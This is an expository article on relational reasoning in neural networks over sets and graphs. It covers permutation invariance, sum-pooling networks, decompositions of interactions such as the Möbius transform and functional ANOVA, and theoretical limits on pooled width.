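# Relational reasoning in neural networks over sets and graphs: how models capture interactions between elements

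## Networks for sets and graphs: the basic terms

Relational reasoning in machine learning means modelling and using interactions between the elements of an input. An interaction is a part of the output that appears only when certain elements occur together. The inputs are collections, such as the atoms of a molecule, the products in a shopping basket or the planets of a solar system. Some questions about a collection can be answered one element at a time, such as the price of a basket, which is the sum of its products' prices. Other questions depend on interactions, such as where a planet will be next month, since the other planets pull on it. Neural networks for collections differ in whether they include a step that compares elements with each other. The terms for describing these networks come from work on sets and graphs.

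### Sets, and why order must not matter

A set is a collection of distinct elements without an order, so that {x, y, z} and {z, y, x} are the same set. Sets also vary in size, and Jurewicz and Derczynski (2021), in *Set-to-Sequence Methods in Machine Learning*, make this a second requirement: one and the same model has to accept sets of different lengths. Each element is itself a list of numbers, or vector. For a planet the list might hold its mass, position and velocity. Xie and Tong (2025), in *Advances in Set Function Learning*, give the point cloud as an example, a set of points on the surface of an object, each with three coordinates, from which a model should tell what the object is. (Strictly, two elements may hold the same numbers, like two identical products in a basket. The networks described here count both.)

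A computer stores a set as a list, and the list has an order that means nothing. A function f of the list is permutation-invariant if its output stays the same when the elements come in another order:

f(x₁, …, x_M) = f(x_π(1), …, x_π(M)) for every reordering π of the M elements.

*On permutation-invariant neural networks* (Kimura, Shimizu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a function on lists is a function on sets exactly when it is permutation-invariant, meaning that its output does not depend on the order of the elements.

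Permutation invariance matters for learning as well as for consistency. Suppose a model should predict the centre of mass of n planets. The answer does not depend on the order in which the planets are listed, but a model without built-in invariance may treat each of the n! orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) as a new problem. Eight planets have 40,320 orderings. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, use this example to argue that in the worst case the number of training examples would have to grow with the number of orderings.

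Other tasks need one output per element, such as predicting where each planet will be after a short time. Reordering the planets should then reorder the predictions in the same way and change nothing else. This property is called permutation equivariance. A task with one answer for the whole set needs an invariant function instead.

### Graphs

A graph consists of elements, called nodes, and edges, each of which joins two nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are usually chemical bonds. The neighbours of a node are the nodes that share an edge with it. A graph can be written as a list of node vectors and a square table, the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 in row u and column v if an edge joins u and v, and a 0 if not. The order of the nodes is again arbitrary. Reordering them changes the list of vectors and also the rows and columns of the matrix, and an invariant function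 must give the same output when all of these change together.

A task on a graph may require one answer for the whole graph, such as the toxicity of a molecule, or one answer per node, such as the function of each protein in a network of proteins (Veličković, 2023, *Everything is Connected*). A model may also have to predict whether an edge exists, for example between a drug and a disease.

One can treat a set as a graph whose edges are unspecified. Two simple choices are to include no edges or to connect every pair of elements. Without edges, the network processes each element separately and combines the results at the end. With every pair connected, any element can affect any other, and the network must learn from the data which connections matter. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, 2025) describes the Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in the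 second way. Its elements are pieces of text, each connected to every other. Many real systems fall between these two cases. Battaglia and colleagues give the example of a solar system whose planets have moons. Every body attracts every other, but one might reasonably ignore the pull between moons of different planets, which leaves a graph with some edges missing.

### Fully connected networks, training and test error

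The basic component of all these models is the fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of neurons. A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1, constant 0 and ReLU turns the inputs (3, 1) into 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. The inputs (1, 3) give 2·1 − 1·3 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. A layer is a row of neurons that all receive the same inputs, and a network is a stack of layers in which the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

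Training sets the weights using examples, each an input paired with its correct output, and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct one. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) describes the usual procedure, gradient descent, which changes all the weights a little at a time in a direction that should lower the average loss over the examples. The goal is a low test error, which is the average error on new examples from the same source. A network can memorise its training examples, reproducing them almost perfectly but still having a large test error.

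As the neuron above shows, a fully connected network that takes the elements of a set as one long list has a separate weight for each position. Its output therefore changes with the order of the elements, and the length of the list is fixed. One could sort the elements into a standard order first, or train on many reordered copies of each set. Xie and Tong write that sorting may discard relationships the model needs, and that reordered copies multiply the training data but give only approximate invariance, since a large set has too many orderings to include them all.

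A third option is to restrict the weights. In *Deep Sets*, Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) studied layers with one number in and one number out per element. For three elements such a layer has nine weights, but they proved that if the layer is equivariant, only two can be chosen freely, one for the element's own value and one for the sum of all the values. If these weights are 2 and 1, and we ignore the activation function, the input (1, 2, 4) has the sum 7 and gives (9, 11, 15). The input (4, 1, 2) gives (15, 9, 11), the same numbers in the new order.

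### Encoder, pooling, decoder

For invariant functions, the same paper proposed a form that most later work on sets starts from:

output = decoder(sum of encoder(x_i) over all elements x_i)

The encoder is a single function that turns each element separately into a vector. Pooling combines these vectors into one, here by adding them up, and the decoder turns that vector into the output. Since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, the network is permutation-invariant whatever the encoder and decoder are. It also accepts sets of any size, because a larger set only adds terms to the sum.

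Pooled width, which papers often call the latent dimension, is the number of entries in the pooled vector. The table shows four hand-made choices of encoder and decoder applied to the numbers 1, 2 and 4, where s is the pooled sum.

| Encoder | Encodings of 1, 2, 4 | Pooled sum s | Decoder | Output | Pooled width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1, 2, 4 | 7 | s | 7 | 1 |
| (1, x) | (1, 1), (1, 2), (1, 4) | (3, 7) | second number ÷ first | 2.33 | 2 |
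| e^x | 2.72, 7.39, 54.60 | 64.71 | log s | 4.17 | 1 |
| e^(3x) | 20.1, 403.4, 162,754.8 | 163,178.3 | (log s) ÷ 3 | 4.0009 | 1 |

The first row computes the sum of the set and the second its mean. The other two approximate the maximum, which is 4. They use a construction from *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2021), with encoder e^(ax) and decoder (log s)/a. The exponential makes the largest element dominate the sum, increasingly so as a grows. For a set of M numbers, the result is never below the maximum and exceeds it by at most (log M)/a, so increasing a can make the error as small as needed.

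The centre of mass of the planets fits the same form. The encoder returns each planet's mass and its mass times its position, and the decoder divides the sum of the second by the sum of the first. The pooled width is two for positions along a line and four for positions in space, which have three coordinates.

In a real model, the encoder and decoder are learned, not written by hand. Both are usually fully connected networks, and training adjusts them together using only the outputs for whole sets. Zaheer and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. Each training example was a set of at most ten images, labelled only with the sum of the digits. On test sets of up to 50 images, the network did much better than recurrent networks, which process a set as a sequence. It was still often wrong on the largest sets, because the best classifiers misread about one such image in a hundred.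 With 50 images, the chance of at least one misreading is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent, which is close to the error rate they observed.

The pooling step can use an average or a maximum instead of a sum. PointNet, a network for point clouds, takes the largest value at each position across the encoded vectors. Kimura and colleagues write its formula as the Deep Sets formula with a maximum in place of the sum.

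### Representing a function and learning it

Someone chose the functions in the table by hand rather than training a network to find them. A network may be able to compute a function with suitable weights even if training does not find those weights from examples, and most of the disagreement about pairs of elements concerns this difference.

Universal approximation is the ability of a type of network, if made large enough, to approximate any function in a given class as closely as desired. Petersen and Zech show that fully connected networks with a single layer of neurons between input and output can do this for every continuous function on a closed and bounded region. Sum-pooling networks can do the same for continuous permutation-invariant functions of a bounded number of elements, provided that the pooled width is large enough. These results establish that a suitable network exists, but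 not how large it has to be for a particular task. Petersen and Zech also show, as a further reason for caution, that a network of fixed size can reach any accuracy with one very special activation function.

Universal approximation also does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the best weights, since training can get stuck at weights that no small change improves. Wagstaff and colleagues note that, for sum pooling, the encoder and decoder needed for a target function exist, but there is no guarantee that a model can learn them. They add that a larger pooled width than the theory requires may well work better in practice. *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also distinguishes universal approximation from learnability and generalisation.

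Sample complexity measures how hard a function is to learn. It is the smallest number of training examples a network and its training method need to reach, with a chosen high probability, a test error below a chosen limit. It depends on the function, the network and the training method, so two networks that can both represent a function may need very different numbers of examples to learn it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) applied this idea in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* by comparing fully connected networks, sum-pooling networks and graph networks, all universal approximators for the tasks in question. They tuned each until it fitted its training set perfectly, so any gap in test accuracy came from how well the networks generalized to new examples.

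### Four ways to combine elements

Networks in this field combine elements by one or more of four mechanisms. A sum-pooling network (Deep Sets) encodes each element separately, adds the results and decodes the sum. A pair network (Relation Network) encodes every pair of elements, adds the results and decodes the sum. In an attention step, each element takes a weighted sum over all elements, with weights computed from pairs. In a message-passing step, each node of a graph updates its vector from the vectors of its neighbours. A pair operation is a step that takes two elements as input at once. Sum pooling has no pair operations. Its encoder receives one element at a time, so the decoder must compute any effect of two elements occurring together from the pooled vector alone.

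## Single contributions and interactions

Wagstaff and colleagues explain interactions using the example of a model that has to assess how well a set of ingredients go together in a meal. Garlic and vanilla each have their own flavour, but a good assessment also has to take into account that they clash. They call modelling and using such effects relational reasoning.

Some numbers make the idea exact. Take the following invented scores, out of ten, which a taster gives to four versions of one dish.

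| Added to the dish | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 5 |
| garlic | 7 |
| vanilla | 6 |
| both | 3 |

### Additive functions and the mixed difference

A function f of a set S is additive if there is a constant c and a function g of single elements such that

f(S) = c + sum of g(x) over all elements x in S

The constant c is the output for the empty set, and g(x) is the single contribution of x. Adding x to a set changes an additive function by g(x), whatever else the set contains. The price of a shopping basket is additive, where c = 0 and g(x) is the price of product x.

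For the dish, the empty set means that the cook adds neither ingredient, so c is 5. Garlic on its own adds 2 and vanilla adds 1. If the score were additive, the dish with both would get 5 + 2 + 1 = 8. It gets 3, and the gap of −5 is the interaction between garlic and vanilla. For any two elements x and y, the same calculation is

interaction of x and y = f({x, y}) − f({x}) − f({y}) + f(∅)

where ∅ is the empty set. Here it gives 3 − 7 − 6 + 5 = −5. This quantity is a mixed difference, or difference of differences, because one can also write it as

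[f({x, y}) − f({y})] − [f({x}) − f(∅)]

The first bracket is the effect of garlic on a dish that already contains vanilla, which is 3 − 6 = −3. The second is its effect on the plain dish, which is +2. The difference is again −5, and swapping the roles of garlic and vanilla gives the same result.

Other fields use the same formula. *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (Jansma, 2024) applies it to two genetic variants and a person's height. Their interaction is the effect of one variant in people who have the other, minus its effect in people who do not. Geneticists call this epistasis. Biochemists measure it in proteins by making two mutations separately and then together, and comparing all three variants with the original protein.

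A negative interaction can arise when one element makes another redundant, without the two conflicting. For example, the maximum of a set of positive numbers, with 0 as the output for the empty set, is 3 for {3}, 5 for {5} and 5 for {3, 5}. The mixed difference is 5 − 3 − 5 + 0 = −3, because the 3 adds nothing once the 5 is there. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, call positive interactions synergy and negative ones redundancy.

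### Interactions of higher order

The interaction between two elements can depend on the rest of the set. Suppose the cook makes the same four dishes again with lobster, and the taster gives these (also invented) scores.

| Added to the dish | Without lobster | With lobster |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 5 | 6 |
| garlic | 7 | 9 |
| vanilla | 6 | 8 |
| both | 3 | 9 |

In the lobster dishes, the interaction between garlic and vanilla is 9 − 9 − 8 + 6 = −2, compared with −5 without lobster. The change of +3 is an interaction among all three ingredients. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2015), in *The context-dependence of mutations*, define the three-way term this way, as how much the interaction of two mutations changes when a third is present. The result is the same whichever ingredient is treated as the third. For example, the interaction between garlic and lobster is +1 without vanilla and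 +4 with it, also a change of +3.

The general formula covers a group T of any size:

m(T) = sum over all subsets U of T of (−1)^(|T| − |U|) × f(U)

where |T| is the number of elements in T. For a single element this gives f({x}) − f(∅), the single contribution, and for two elements it gives the mixed difference. Adding up the terms m(T) for all subsets T of a set S, including the empty one, gives back f(S) exactly. The dish with all three ingredients has a constant of 5, single contributions of 2, 1 and 1, pairwise interactions of −5, 1 and 1, and a three-way interaction of 3, which add up to 9.

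Mathematicians call m the Möbius transform of f. In cooperative game theory, it is called the Harsanyi dividend. The elements are players, f(S) is what a group S of players can earn, and m(S) is the part of those earnings that no smaller group within S accounts for. Fumagalli and colleagues note that m is the only measure whose terms add up to f(S) for every S.

The order of a term is the number of elements in T. Single contributions have order one and pairwise interactions order two. When f is permutation-invariant and treats all elements by the same rule, as the networks for sets do, one function g₁ gives the single contribution of every element and one symmetric function g₂ gives the interaction of every pair:

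f(S) = c + sum of g₁(x) over elements + sum of g₂(x, y) over pairs + terms of order three and higher

A function of a set of n elements can be decomposed into 2ⁿ terms, one for each subset. For ten elements that is 1,024 terms, of which 45 are pairwise and 120 are three-way. Every function of a finite set has such a decomposition, so its existence is not evidence of interactions. A claim about interactions is a claim about which terms are zero or small enough to ignore. If all terms above order two are zero, the interaction between two elements doesn't depend on what else the set contains. We can't infer from the pairwise terms that the higher-order terms are zero because, as Poelwijk and colleagues point out, a function with no pairwise interactions may still have higher-order ones.

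### Averages in place of the empty set

Comparing with the empty set does not always make sense. The centre of mass of no planets is undefined, and a house cannot lack a latitude. Instead of removing an element, one can average over the values it might take, which requires a probability distribution over the inputs. The resulting decomposition is the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), or Hoeffding decomposition. It splits a function of d inputs into

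f(x₁, …, x_d) = constant + terms in one input + terms in two inputs + … + one term in all d inputs

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, give the formula for inputs that are statistically independent, which goes back to Hoeffding's work of 1948. It is the Möbius formula with one replacement. Where the Möbius formula has the output for a smaller set U, this one has the average output when the inputs in U keep their values and all others vary at random. The constant is the overall average. The term for input 1 is the average output at the given value x₁, minus the overall average. The pairwise term for a function of two inputs is

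f(x₁, x₂) − (average at x₁) − (average at x₂) + overall average

If the cook leaves out the lobster and tosses one fair coin for garlic and another for vanilla, the average score is (5 + 7 + 6 + 3) ÷ 4 = 5.25. Dishes with garlic average 5 and dishes without it average 5.5, so garlic lowers the score by 0.5 on average. This is the average of its effect without vanilla, which is the +2 measured from the plain dish, and its effect with vanilla, which is −3. The pairwise term is −1.25 for the dishes with both or neither ingredient and +1.25 for the other two. Its mixed difference is still −5.

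When the inputs are independent, the variance of the output is the sum of the variances of the terms, so we can calculate the share due to interactions. For the dish, the garlic term contributes about 0.06, the vanilla term 0.56 and the pairwise term 1.56, out of a total of 2.19. The interaction therefore accounts for about 71 per cent of the variance.

### XOR, AND and the product of two numbers

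XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The table compares it with AND, which outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and OR, which outputs 1 if at least one is. The averages are for independent inputs that are 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Function | Effect of one input when the other is 0 | Average effect of one input | Mixed difference | Share of variance from the interaction |
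|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 | 0 | −2 | 100% |
| AND | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| OR | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 33% |

Measured from the input pair (0, 0), XOR has two single effects of 1 and an interaction of −2. Averaged over all four input pairs, it has no single effects, because changing one input from 0 to 1 raises the output as often as it lowers it. If the four pairs are equally likely, knowing one input gives no information about the output, which also matters for whether gradient descent can learn the function. AND has only an interaction when measured from (0, 0), but when averaged over all four pairs, two thirds of its variance comes from single effects.

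Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that AND and OR are both XOR plus single effects. Their interaction parts have the same size and opposite signs. They also wrote down four models of the same function, each a sum of single terms and an interaction term. The terms have different values in each model but the outputs are identical, so a reader who interpreted the terms would draw contradictory conclusions. The functional ANOVA removes this ambiguity by assigning to the single terms everything they can account for.

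The decomposition also depends on the input distribution. If each input of XOR is 1 with probability p, the average effect of one input is 1 − 2p. At p = 0.5 this effect is zero and the interaction accounts for all of the variance. At p = 0.1 the effect is 0.8 and the interaction's share falls to about 22 per cent. As p approaches zero, the average effect approaches 1, which is the effect measured from the reference point (0, 0). Fumagalli and colleagues treat a fixed reference point as a special case of averaging, with all the probability on a single point.

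The product of two numbers, x × y, is the usual textbook example of an interaction. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, point out that it is a pure interaction only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have mean zero. The reason is visible if one writes the product in terms of the means μ and ν of x and y:

x × y = μν + ν(x − μ) + μ(y − ν) + (x − μ)(y − ν)

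The two middle terms each depend on a single input. For independent inputs with variance 1, the last term has variance 1 and the middle terms have variances ν² and μ². If both means are 2, the interaction accounts for 1/9 of the variance. If both are 10, it accounts for 1/201, so an additive function could explain more than 99 per cent of the product's variance. A low test error on such data would therefore be weak evidence that a model had learned to multiply.

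Biologists have disagreed over results for this reason. Park, Metzger and Thornton reanalysed 20 sets of measurements on protein variants and concluded that interactions between mutations mattered less than earlier work had suggested. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, replied that many of the original analyses, which had measured effects from a reference protein, produce exactly the same fitted function as the new method, which measures them from the average. Their illustration is the AND function. With inputs coded as 0 and 1 its only non-zero coefficient is an interaction of 1. With inputs coded as −1 and +1, the constant, both single coefficients and the interaction are all 1/4. On their account, the difference between the conclusions lay in how the two groups interpreted the coefficients. (The reanalysis also allowed for a nonlinear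 output scale, to which Dupic and colleagues objected separately.)

### The scale of the output

Taking the logarithm turns a product of positive numbers into a sum, since log(x × y) = log x + log y. So whether x and y interact can depend on the scale used for the output. Suppose 10 per cent of patients recover without treatment, 20 per cent with drug A, 30 per cent with drug B and 60 per cent with both (invented figures). *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives two formulas for the interaction. On the additive scale it is the mixed difference, 60 − 20 − 30 + 10 = 20 percentage points. On the multiplicative scale it is the ratio (60 × 10) ÷ (20 × 30) = 1. A ratio of 1 means no interaction, because drug A doubles the recovery rate and drug B triples it whether or not the patient takes the other drug.

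If both drugs have an effect, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. If the recovery rates are a with only A, b with only B and n with neither, the multiplicative prediction for both drugs is ab/n and the additive prediction is a + b − n. These differ by (a − n)(b − n)/n, which is zero only if at least one of the drugs has no effect. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states the same rule for epidemiology: if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one varies with the other on at least one of these scales.

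Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, found that the scale on which a trait is measured can strongly affect whether an interaction appears. They studied about 300,000 people in the UK Biobank, a British health database, using polygenic scores, which combine the estimated effects of many genetic variants into one number. For height in centimetres, the effect of the score differed between men and women, with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻²⁹ (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no interaction). When they took the logarithm of height, the p-value rose to 0.09 and the evidence for an interaction disappeared. This is likely because variants change height by a percentage, which is more centimetres in a taller person. Across 32 traits, they found 188 significant interactions between a score and sex. Taking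 the logarithm of the trait removed 23 per cent of these, and raising the trait to some power (such as its square or square root) removed 46 per cent. For testosterone, however, most interactions with sex remained on every scale they tried.

Some interactions remain under any rescaling that keeps the outputs in the same order. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that a suitable rescaling can remove the interaction between two factors if each always works in the same direction, but no rescaling can remove it if the direction of an effect reverses. Costantino and colleagues give XOR as the simplest example of a reversal. Garlic and vanilla are another, since garlic raises the score of the plain dish from 5 to 7 but lowers that of the vanilla dish from 6 to 3. On any increasing scale, the first change is still a rise and the second a fall, so the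 mixed difference cannot be zero.

The subject sometimes determines the scale on which to look for interactions. Poelwijk and colleagues write that one must first state what it would mean for two mutations to act independently. When two proteins bind to each other, independent effects add up in the free energy of binding, so that is the scale to use. For a neural network that classifies inputs, the choice is often between a probability and the unbounded score from which the network computes it. Suppose the score is −4 for the empty set, each of two elements adds 2, and the usual S-shaped (logistic) function converts scores to probabilities. The score is additive, so its mixed difference is 0. The probabilities are 0.018 with neither element, 0.119 with only one and 0.5 with both, so their mixed difference is 0.28.

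### Interaction and correlation

People who buy bread often buy butter too, so the two products are correlated in the data, but they don't interact in their effect on the price of the basket, which is still the sum of the item prices. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana note that a correlation between two variables does not imply that they interact in their effect on the outcome, and that an interaction does not imply a correlation. The phrase "pairwise dependency" can mean either a correlation, where two inputs tend to occur together, or an interaction, where the effect of one input on the output depends on the other.

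Single contributions and interactions are easy to confuse when one judges inputs by how well they predict an output. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives an example with two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and agree three times out of four. The output is 4x₁ + 4x₂, which is additive, and its variance is 12. Either input alone explains 9 of the 12, because it also carries information about the other. Together they explain 12, less than 9 + 9 = 18, even though the function has no interaction.

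The two effects can also cancel out. In another example from König and colleagues, the output is x₁ + x₂ with uncorrelated inputs in one version, and x₁ + x₂ + √6 × x₁x₂ with a correlation of 0.5 between the inputs in the other. In both versions, each input alone explains half of the variance and the two together explain all of it, so one cannot tell from predictive power whether the function contains an interaction. They separate the two effects by first fitting the best additive function and counting only what is left over as interaction.

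When inputs are correlated, the functional ANOVA formula can also assign an interaction to a plain sum. Take f = x₁ + x₂, where both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. Given x₁, the average of x₂ is 0.5x₁, so the average output is 1.5x₁, which is the single term for x₁. The single term for x₂ is likewise 1.5x₂. The pairwise term is the remainder, −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. A table in Fumagalli and colleagues shows the same effect for linear functions in general. They also describe a marginal version, which averages over x₂ as if it were independent of x₁. This version gives the sum no interaction, but it evaluates the function on combinations of inputs that may never occur.

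Giles Hooker's 2007 generalized functional ANOVA avoids the false interaction in a different way, by requiring each term to be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its inputs. The term −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ breaks this rule because it is correlated with x₁, so x₁ + x₂ decomposes into just x₁ and x₂. For a long time the generalized terms had no explicit formula like Hoeffding's. Ferrere and colleagues found a set of basic functions that can be used to build them for continuous inputs. Their theorem assumes that the inputs lie in a bounded region where the probability density is nowhere near zero.

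Correlation and interaction do coincide for one particular function, the logarithm of the probability of the data. Let p₁₁ be the share of baskets with both bread and butter, p₁₀ and p₀₁ the shares with only one of them, and p₀₀ the share with neither. The mixed difference of the log-probability is

log [(p₁₁ × p₀₀) ÷ (p₁₀ × p₀₁)]

which is zero exactly when the two purchases are independent. If 40 per cent of baskets contain both products, 40 per cent neither and 10 per cent each of them alone, it is log 16, or about 2.8. Jansma derives the interaction strengths in models of magnetism from the same formula, with all other variables held at 0. A model that estimates how probable a basket is therefore has to represent this interaction, and a model that computes the price does not.

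### What a claim about interactions has to specify

Whether two inputs interact can depend on the output scale, so the scale is chosen first. Once it is fixed, the reference point does not affect whether a function of two inputs is additive. The input distribution does not affect this either, as long as every combination of inputs can occur and the decomposition assigns no interaction to a plain sum. The same holds for the highest order of interaction in a larger set of inputs. XOR has an interaction by every such measure, while the total price of a basket of goods has none.

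The size and sign of a single contribution, and the share of the variance an interaction explains, all depend on the reference point or the distribution, as the effect of garlic did, so statements about them need to specify which one was used. In a set of three or more elements, even whether two particular elements interact may depend on what else is present.

The input distribution also limits what anyone can learn from examples. If customers buy bread and butter only together, the data contain only baskets with both or neither. An additive function and one with a strong interaction can fit these baskets equally well and differ only on baskets with just one of the two, which never occur. A network that predicts such data perfectly may have learned either function.

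## What a sum over single elements can say about pairs

In a sum-pooling network, any interaction in the output has to come from the decoder. A decoder that multiplies pooled numbers can produce interactions, but if it only takes a weighted sum of them and adds a constant, the network is additive and its output has no interactions. Zweig and Bruna (2022), in *Exponential Separations in Symmetric Neural Networks*, point out that an earlier proof that sum pooling cannot represent a certain pair function applies only to networks with no decoder after the sum.

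### Squared differences

Take a set of n numbers and add up (x_i − x_j)² over all ordered pairs. A set with one element gives 0, so the single contributions are all zero. The interaction of x and y is 2(x − y)², and there are no interactions of higher order. The function therefore consists entirely of pairwise interactions, and its definition seems to require comparing every element with every other. Multiplying out the square shows that this is unnecessary:

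(x_i − x_j)² = x_i² − 2x_i x_j + x_j²

When i and j both run over the whole set, the first term adds up to n times the sum of squares, and so does the last. The middle term adds up to −2 times the sum of all products x_i x_j. That sum of products equals (x₁ + … + x_n)², because multiplying the bracket by itself gives every product once. Therefore

sum of (x_i − x_j)² over all ordered pairs = 2n × (sum of squares) − 2 × (sum)²

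For the set {1, 4, 6}, the differences are 3, 5 and 2, with squares 9, 25 and 4. These squares add up to 38, and the left side counts each pair twice, so it equals 76. On the right side, the squares of the elements add up to 53 and the elements add up to 11, which gives 2 × 3 × 53 − 2 × 11² = 318 − 242 = 76.

The sum of (x − y)² over all ordered pairs in a set of n numbers equals 2n∑x² − 2(∑x)². A sum-pooling network can compute this with the encoder (1, x, x²). For {1, 4, 6}, the pooled vector is (3, 11, 53), and the decoder computes 2·3·53 − 2·11² = 76. The pooled vector has three entries however large the set is. For 1,000 elements, the network encodes 1,000 numbers instead of a million ordered pairs. Dividing the sum by 2n² gives the variance, here 4.22, so the variance of a set is also a function of its pairs.

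### The rank of a pair function

The identity works because the product of two pooled sums contains every pair:

(sum of a(x_i)) × (sum of b(x_j)) = sum of a(x_i) × b(x_j) over all ordered pairs

The rank of a pair function g(x, y) is the smallest number r of products needed to write it as a sum a₁(x)b₁(y) + … + a_r(x)b_r(y). To add up g over all ordered pairs, a network can pool each a and each b separately, multiply the matching sums and add the r results. This takes at most 2r pooled numbers. If g is symmetric, r are enough, because each b is then a weighted sum of the a's. For example, the squared difference, x² × 1 − 2 × x × y + 1 × y², has rank three, and the three pooled numbers are the sums of 1, x and x² over the set.

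| Pair function g(x, y) | Rank | Pooled numbers |
|---|---|---|
| x × y | 1 | sum |
| (x − y)² | 3 | count, sum, sum of squares |
| (x − y)⁴ | 5 | count, sums of the first four powers |
| squared distance between two points in space | 5 | count, sum of each coordinate, sum of squared lengths |
| 1 if x and y are the same of m products, otherwise 0 | m | number of each product |

These sums include the pairing of each element with itself. To leave those pairs out, the network also sums g(x, x) over the elements and subtracts the result. For example, the products of different elements in {1, 4, 6} add up to 4 + 6 + 24 = 34, which equals (11² − 53) ÷ 2, where 11 is the sum of the elements and 53 is the sum of their squares. Linear attention, which takes less computation than standard attention, also replaces a sum over pairs with sums over single elements.

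The last row of the table shows that a simple question can have a high rank. For a shop with 10,000 products, counting matching pairs in a basket takes 10,000 pooled numbers with this method. One number is enough if the encoder turns product number c into 10^c and no count reaches ten. A basket with two of product 0 and three of product 2 then has the pooled sum 302, whose digits are the counts. Zaheer and colleagues used a similar code to prove that one pooled number is enough for sets drawn from any list of possible elements, even an infinite one.

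Wagstaff and colleagues objected that no computer can carry out this construction. In their example, the elements are greyscale images of 256 × 256 pixels, of which there are 2 to the power 524,288. An image far down the list changes the pooled number too little for any real decoder to detect. They therefore required the encoder and decoder to be continuous, meaning that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. Neural networks with the usual activation functions are continuous.

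### Sets of single numbers

With continuous functions, n pooled numbers are enough for any continuous permutation-invariant function of n single numbers. The encoder returns the powers x, x², …, xⁿ. For {1, 4, 6}, the pooled vector is (11, 53, 281), and from it one can calculate the coefficients of the polynomial

t³ − 11t² + 34t − 24 = (t − 1)(t − 4)(t − 6)

whose roots are the three elements. The pooled vector thus identifies the set, and the decoder can in principle recover all the elements and compute anything from them, including interactions of every order. Zaheer and colleagues proved this with a pooled width of n + 1, and Wagstaff and colleagues reduced it to n.

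They also proved that n is the minimum. The case of two numbers between −1 and 1 shows why. Suppose the target is the distance |x − y| and the pooled width is one. The average of encoder(1) and encoder(−1) lies between those two values, so a continuous encoder must take that average value at some point a. The sets {1, −1} and {a, a} then have the same pooled number, although their distances are 2 and 0. The decoder gives both sets the same output, so it is wrong by at least 1 on one of them. A network that always outputs 1 has a worst-case error of 1.

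For larger sets, Wagstaff and colleagues used a target that sorts the numbers from largest to smallest and then alternately adds and subtracts them. With three numbers, this is the largest minus the middle one plus the smallest, which always lies between −1 and 1. The target equals 1 on every set of the form {1, a, a} and −1 on every set of the form {b, b, −1}. If the pooled width is two, every continuous encoder gives some set of the first form the same pooled vector as some set of the second. For example, the encoder (x, x²) gives both {1, −½, −½} and {½, ½, −1} the pooled vector (0, 1.5). Since the correct outputs are 1 and −1, any network with a pooled width of two has a worst-case error of at least 1, which is no better than always outputting 0. Adding the sum of cubes as a third pooled number separates these two sets, since it is 0.75 for the first and −0.75 for the second.

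In general, the two pooled vectors match if

encoder(1) + 2 × encoder(a) = 2 × encoder(b) + encoder(−1)

With a pooled width of two, this is two equations in the two unknowns a and b. Having as many unknowns as equations does not guarantee a solution, but Wagstaff and colleagues used the Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology to prove that one exists. The theorem states that if a continuous function from a cube to a space of the same dimension takes opposite values at opposite points of the cube's surface, it is zero somewhere in the cube. The alternating signs in the sum make it possible to write the equation in this form.

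The bound applies to the hardest functions of n numbers. The sum of squared differences needs only three pooled numbers for a set of any size, although every term in it depends on a pair of elements. The maximum requires n pooled numbers to compute exactly, but one is enough to approximate it. The required width therefore depends on the function and the accuracy required, and interactions alone do not make it large.

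### A function that needs exponential width

Elements usually have several coordinates, and pooling the powers of each coordinate separately can give different sets the same sums. For example, {(0, 0), (1, 1)} and {(0, 1), (1, 0)} both contain the values 0 and 1 in each coordinate. To tell them apart, the encoder can also output the product of the two coordinates, which sums to 1 for the first set and 0 for the second. For n elements with D coordinates each, pooling all such products up to total degree n takes "n + D choose n" minus 1 numbers, which is about 138 billion for 20 elements with 20 coordinates.

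Zweig and Bruna asked whether a much smaller width could suffice, and proved that for networks with analytic activations it cannot. An analytic function is one that equals a power series around each point, such as the exponential function. They constructed a function that a pair network of pooled width one can approximate as closely as desired, while a sum-pooling network needs a width exponential in the smaller of D and √n. Leaving aside a small adjustment, the function is the sum over all ordered pairs of

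μ(x₁y₁) × μ(x₂y₂) × … × μ(x_D y_D), where μ(z) = (z − ¼) ÷ (z/4 − 1)

Here x₁ and y₁ are the first coordinates of the two elements, and so on. A pair network computes the product for each pair in its encoder and adds up the results, and the decoder returns the sum unchanged. The encoder can multiply the factors two at a time, so its depth needs to grow only with the logarithm of D.

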